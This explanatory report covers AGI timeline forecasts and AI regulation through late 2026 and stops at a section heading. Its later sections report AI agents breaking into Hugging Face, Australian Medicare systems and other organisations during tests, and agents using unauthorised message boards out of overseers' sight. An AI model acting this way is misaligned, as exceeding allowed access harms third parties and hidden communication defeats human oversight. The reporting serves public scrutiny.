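AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a survey of published researchers can also attract people who are unusually optimistic about their field. The two biases could push the result in opposite directions.

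Company researchers tend to expect faster change. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at AI companies. Company staff see models before the public does. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. This access gives company staff better information than outsiders, but they also have shares in the companies and may have joined because they already expected AGI soon.

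Experts within a single panel also disagree, and a median forecast doesn't show how much they disagree or how uncertain each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports the oldest comparable survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which the median expert expected high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. The 2042 date in the latest AI Impacts survey falls within that range, even though only the later respondents had seen ChatGPT.

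### How the AI Futures Project builds a forecast

A trend-based forecast replaces the general question of when AGI will arrive with several smaller ones. The AI Futures Project's method has roughly these steps:

1. **Choose a milestone.** One is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. **Choose a measure that rises towards it.** The project first used METR's time horizons. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters admit that they did not know which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would. They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI.
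3. **Estimate its growth.** An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they calculate how long it takes for the uplift minus 1 to double.
4. **Choose the value that corresponds to the milestone.**
5. **Extend the trend to that value.**
6. **Allow for feedback and uncertainty.** A computer model lets AI speed up its own development and runs many times with different plausible inputs. The median date across those runs is the model's forecast.
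7. **Adjust by judgment** for anything the model leaves out.

A rough example shows why step 4 matters. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's staff recently said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. Suppose the earlier poll was four months before October 2026. The uplift minus 1 then rose from 5 to 11, doubling about every three and a half months. If the milestone requires an uplift of 50, the trend reaches it around June 2027. If it requires 500, the trend reaches it about a year later. Nobody knows the right value, and the starting figures are staff estimates, which have been unreliable in programming trials.

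In November the project applied several methods to the superhuman AI researcher, mostly using evidence from inside Anthropic:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the recent speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
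| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods draw heavily on METR's report and Anthropic's own measurements. An error in either would shift several dates together. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold speed-up, it made progress only about 1.3 times as fast, whereas the AI Futures forecasts assume 1.7 times.

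In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The forecasters kept only the runs in which this happened, then took the new median. This is a standard way to account for new evidence, but it works well only if the model is basically right, and such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt that it is. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong somewhere and have not worked out why. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

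Zvi expects rapid progress but thinks some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The sceptics' arguments

In October 2026, 52.4% of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews survey said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the same survey, 22.3% said AGI already existed. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers disagree even about whether AGI exists today.

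Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate, so even a tiny chance of a fatal mistake at each token makes a very long answer almost certain to fail. Recent results have badly weakened this argument. Agents have completed jobs that took millions of tokens, including computer-checked mathematical proofs, because they can test their work and go back to fix mistakes.

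LeCun's other main argument, that models can't learn enough about the physical world from text, has held up better. Video models still make mistakes in basic physics. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, doesn't require physical work.

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do poorly on problems unlike their training data, which ARC-AGI-3 tested directly. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, together with the new proofs, is strong evidence against the claim that these models can only repeat variations on what they have seen. But Marcus has also long recommended combining neural networks with programs that follow explicit logical rules. A language model working with the Lean proof checker found the proofs, so they support that recommendation even though they weaken his argument about neural networks.

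Karpathy expected a ten-year wait for more practical reasons. He said that models could not keep learning from experience as an employee does, and that reliability improves slowly, with the step from 90% to 99% taking about as much work as the step from 99% to 99.9%. His argument has weakened the least of those the sceptics made. Both problems remain despite Astra's note-keeping, and agents are still unreliable even at everyday tasks.

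Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027 because companies cannot keep paying for the necessary increases in training compute for long. In 2025 he estimated from developers' published charts that reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times as much training compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computation per answer. Results from 2026 can't refute his forecast, but they show no early sign of a slowdown. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating over the next year, though according to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

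### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on well-defined tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result that it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). One such miss could be bad luck, but there have been others:

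- **Famous mathematical problems:** In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. It very probably did so in September 2026.
- **Time horizons:** In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.
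- **Faster AI research:** Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's best estimates imply about 1.7 times at Anthropic.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders, by contrast, have tended to predict advances too early, especially in AI's effect on real work. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest person within two years. In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's own merged code, and few other companies use AI as heavily.

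The deadline for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has not quite passed, but no public model comes close to meeting Amodei's definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the forecast into specific, testable claims and judged it unlikely to come true, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction.

### How AI 2027 has done

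*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could automate its own development by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median forecast of 2028, that his co-authors had later ones, and that readers might treat the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said they had accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail. Some of those details are almost certain to be wrong, but readers can check them.

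*Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that events were about a month behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, published a fuller review in February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's explosive final phase would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

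The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Progress on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research, was 17% of the predicted amount, and uplift was the measure closest to the scenario's central claim. One reply was that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. By November the authors calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. If METR's estimate is right, uplift is now ahead of the prediction, after lagging further behind than any other measure.

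Lifland and Kokotajlo have revised their forecasts in both directions as new evidence has appeared. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by January 2026. His median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before METR's report and is now 2027. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Others made similar revisions. The slower progress of 2025 made full automation of AI research before 2028 seem to require a breakthrough, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

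The forecasts depend heavily on the latest few months of data. A year of results can move one date by four years, and a single report can move another by three. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but it means the 2027 dates could move back again if the next models perform worse than expected.

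## How laws have moved since 2021

Laws change much more slowly than forecasts. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

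The table lists each main legal step beside a leading model that the public could use that month. Where several models were close, the choice is a matter of judgment.

| Date | Legal step | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 |
| October 2022 | US restricts exports of AI chips to China | GPT-3 family |
| August 2023 | China's rules on generative AI take effect | GPT-4 |
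| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report on their largest models | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | o1-preview |
| January 2025 | President Trump repeals Biden's order | o1 |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | GPT-5 |
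| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act; Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | GPT-5.2 |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | Claude Fable 5 |
| July 2026 | EU postpones its high-risk duties; China's rules on human-like AI take effect | Claude Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | EU gains power to fine model developers | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | GPT-6 Astra |
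| November 2026 | US restricts Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres | GPT-6.2 Astra |

EU negotiators agreed the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the model they knew. By the time the Commission could enforce those rules, METR's longest measured time horizon had grown from a few minutes to at least 16 hours.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

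The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. That approach suits general-purpose models poorly, because a developer can't know whether a customer will use the model to write poems or to rank applicants.

ChatGPT appeared a week before EU member states agreed their position on the proposed AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted such binding rules in November, but the final deal in December included them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for new general-purpose models began a year later. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

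Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with exceptions for some open-weight models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, but can argue that its model is an exception. It also has to run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

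By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a model like Muse Spark Open would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after pretraining on about 40 trillion tokens, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about 400 trillion. The EU can therefore regulate models that the American laws described below would miss. The Commission can also designate a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough, which matters because efficiency gains let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

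A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, however, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have applied. The delay matters less to frontier developers than to a company that sells recruitment software, because the amendments did not postpone the separate duties for general-purpose models.

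The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, four months after the Omnibus. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

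### The first enforcement in Europe

The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. Its maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1 billion or more, because it would be based on the much higher revenue of 2026.

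The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A harder case had begun in July, when, during a test, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during tests that should have been simulations. A misconfiguration by Anthropic's testing partner had given the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

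In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, outside testing and monitoring. On 6 November it sent more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

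The Commission says it has only requested information, although some news reports called its October requests an investigation. It says it is assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The EU has not fined any developer under these rules.

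The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the rules apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption would also help little if customers were already using the model. No court has ruled on where testing ends.

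Press accounts also disagree about whether the Commission can inspect a model before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that it can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, which fits the official's statement better.

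### Presidential orders and the White House Accord

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers, under a Cold War law on defence production, to report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to share their safety test results and describe how they protected the model's weights. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

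Trump issued an order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump postponed signing it over concerns that it would hold back American companies.

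The process under the order has three steps:

1. Security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government early access and work with it to choose the first outside users.

Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can refuse to take part without breaking the law. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that five developers had already agreed to testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft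 and xAI.

The administration has since completed the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September a group of organisations was still asking it to publish the document, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, Brockman said the government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. Outsiders can't easily judge what that means because they can't see the framework and the test is classified.

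On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the issue. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

### California and New York

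The binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their use.

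Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ and revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
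| Main duties | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
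| Binding from | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The revenue test can exempt a leading laboratory while its revenue is low, as it would have exempted Anthropic in 2024. The fines are small for the largest developers: in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The requirement to publish may have more effect, since an attorney general, a journalist or an employee can compare what a company does with what it promised. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

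SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers might therefore not have to report agents that break into another company's servers without hurting anyone, even though Virkkunen treated such cases as reportable in Europe.

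Other states have had mixed results. Illinois lawmakers considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 despite a technology trade group's request for a veto. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. Utah's HB 286 used California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

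### Federal moves against state laws

The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress want a single national standard that would override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Their attempts so far are:

- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **November 2025:** Republicans tried to revive the idea, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
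- **11 December 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **June 2026:** A House draft proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.
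- **1 July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out that none of these is a federal statute. A president can tell government lawyers to sue a state or attach conditions to some grants, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law. California's SB 53 therefore still applies. But the pressure can work without a court ruling. Utah's bill failed after a letter, and Colorado rewrote its law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

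Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small companies, which may stop serving some states. This argument is stronger against the many state laws on chatbots and age checks than against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Fiefia replied to a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

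The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

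### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress meets in January, and its leaders have not decided whether a special committee will handle AI.

Even with large majorities, Democrats may not be able to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate.

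The old Congress may still pass AI provisions in the annual defence bill. In early December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add three measures on chips, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar products to China, and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips.
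- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The Match Act** would tighten controls on chip-making machines and press allied countries to do the same.

Eastland says the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. Negotiators had not yet published the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. They would control where chips go but not require an American developer to test a model or report an incident.

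Congress has moved faster to help build data centres. On 3 December Trump signed a law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. New data centres will have to show how they will pay for any increase in electricity demand, or build their own power supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

### Export controls

Export controls are the clearest case of a government moving quickly on AI. On 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules were fully in effect within two weeks. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for China, and the department restricted those a year later.

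The department acted even faster in November 2026, when a rule issued on the 16th took effect three days later. Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has.

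Rules that an administration can make quickly are also easy to reverse. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide limits on chip exports and controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration withdrew them that May, two days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

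### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has a well-regarded testing body but no law for frontier models. It set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Its September 2026 update on AI policy included no bill to do this, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one.

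China regulated chatbots before any Western government did. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent banned content, including political content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules were written mainly to control what the public sees, and they do not cover models that a company keeps for internal research. They are therefore weak evidence that China could act as quickly against dangers inside a laboratory.

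The same agency published draft rules on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, in December 2025. The draft required services to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to step in if they showed signs of suicide risk. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months after the draft. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their custom human-like agents before that date, according to the South China Morning Post.

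The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Neither arrangement imposes duties on developers, but a working channel could help the two governments tell a runaway agent from a deliberate attack.

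## Why policy falls behind

Scholars were explaining delays like the AI Act's long before ChatGPT. The two best-known explanations give different causes, and a newer one, written with AI in mind, describes a third.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that governments face a problem of timing, which *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to control it well, because most appear only after people start using it widely. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

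*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. There is also historical evidence against the strongest version of it. Regulators eventually made manufacturers build cleaner cars, though millions of dirty ones were already on the roads. Civil aviation became very safe, partly because competent organisations run it and carefully track minor failures.

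According to the law review article, control is harder when a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that description much better than cars or aircraft do.

### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law. In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant and others argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, getting slower. As a result, some problems have outdated rules and others have none.

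A government could face either Collingridge's dilemma or the pacing problem without the other. A parliament that passed laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but it still wouldn't know what to forbid when a technology was new. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, however, considers the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more emphasis on its social causes, according to the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*.

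The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments set up after the 2023 AI summit in Britain, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI can improve suddenly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), explains that a government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

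Two thought experiments separate the three claims.

| Claim | Would it go away if laws could pass overnight? | Would it go away if AI stopped improving? |
|---|---|---|
| Collingridge's dilemma | No. The harms would still be unclear early on, and people who depend on AI would still resist control later | No. Businesses would keep building around existing models |
| Pacing problem | Yes | Yes, once the law caught up |
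| Evidence dilemma | No. Lawmakers would still have to choose between weak evidence and waiting | Mostly, because research on the risks could catch up |

Faster lawmaking would therefore solve only one of the three problems.

### Speed

If AI's time horizon doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Suppose lawmakers draft a bill with agents in mind that can complete two-hour tasks half the time, and the law takes effect 24 months later. If the length of the tasks agents can complete at that success rate doubles every 4 months, it will have grown 64-fold by then, to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. If it doubles every 7 months, it will have grown about 11-fold, to about 22 hours.

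A two-year wait for AI legislation is not unusually long. An Australian Senate committee recommended an AI law in late 2024 after an eight-month inquiry, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. In September 2026 the government was still preparing AI laws for the following year, Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported.

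The calculation matters most for rules that depend on what AI can do, such as a list of required safety tests. Longer time horizons do not make every law obsolete, since a ban on fraud applies however capable the fraudster's software is.

The speed of AI development also can't explain why Congress is slow on problems that change less quickly. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Congress has also done little about a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it. Yet the US government put its November 2026 chip rule into effect in three days. Governments can move quickly when an agency already has the legal power to act and its leaders want to use it.

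### What companies know and governments don't

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did in internal tests. They also use models they have not released. *The AI risk repository* (2024) points out that regulators without this knowledge struggle to write rules aimed at specific dangers. Two incidents in 2026 show how long such knowledge can take to reach a government.

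OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI later said it had traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. The company took ten days to tell Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026), and the public found out that same week.

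Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. They found that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but they did not establish when OpenAI first knew of the agents' behaviour. Their findings therefore neither confirm nor refute Senator Josh Hawley's claim on 9 September that OpenAI had known and let the tests continue, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Two months after the attack, Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, still had to write to the company to ask what it had known.

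The Australian case is better documented because the government had to publish almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Most of these dates come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by the Australian Computer Society.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | An OpenAI agent retrieves non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal; nobody notices |
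| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing |
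| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

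The public learned of the breach after 97 days. OpenAI did not know about it for up to 54 of those days, and the Australian government did not know until at least 29 days after OpenAI did. The news then took 9 days to reach the prime minister's office and another 5 to reach the public. A legal duty to report incidents would have directly shortened only the delay between OpenAI learning of the breach and the government learning of it.

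OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. This strongly supports the view that governments depend on what companies choose to tell them.

But the 54 days show that companies don't always know what their own agents have done. OpenAI has since been spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations. If a regulator had demanded a list of incidents in July, OpenAI could not have supplied a complete one.

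Companies also have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property and security, but add that secrecy can hide bad practices, such as using unlicensed data.

### Technical staff in government

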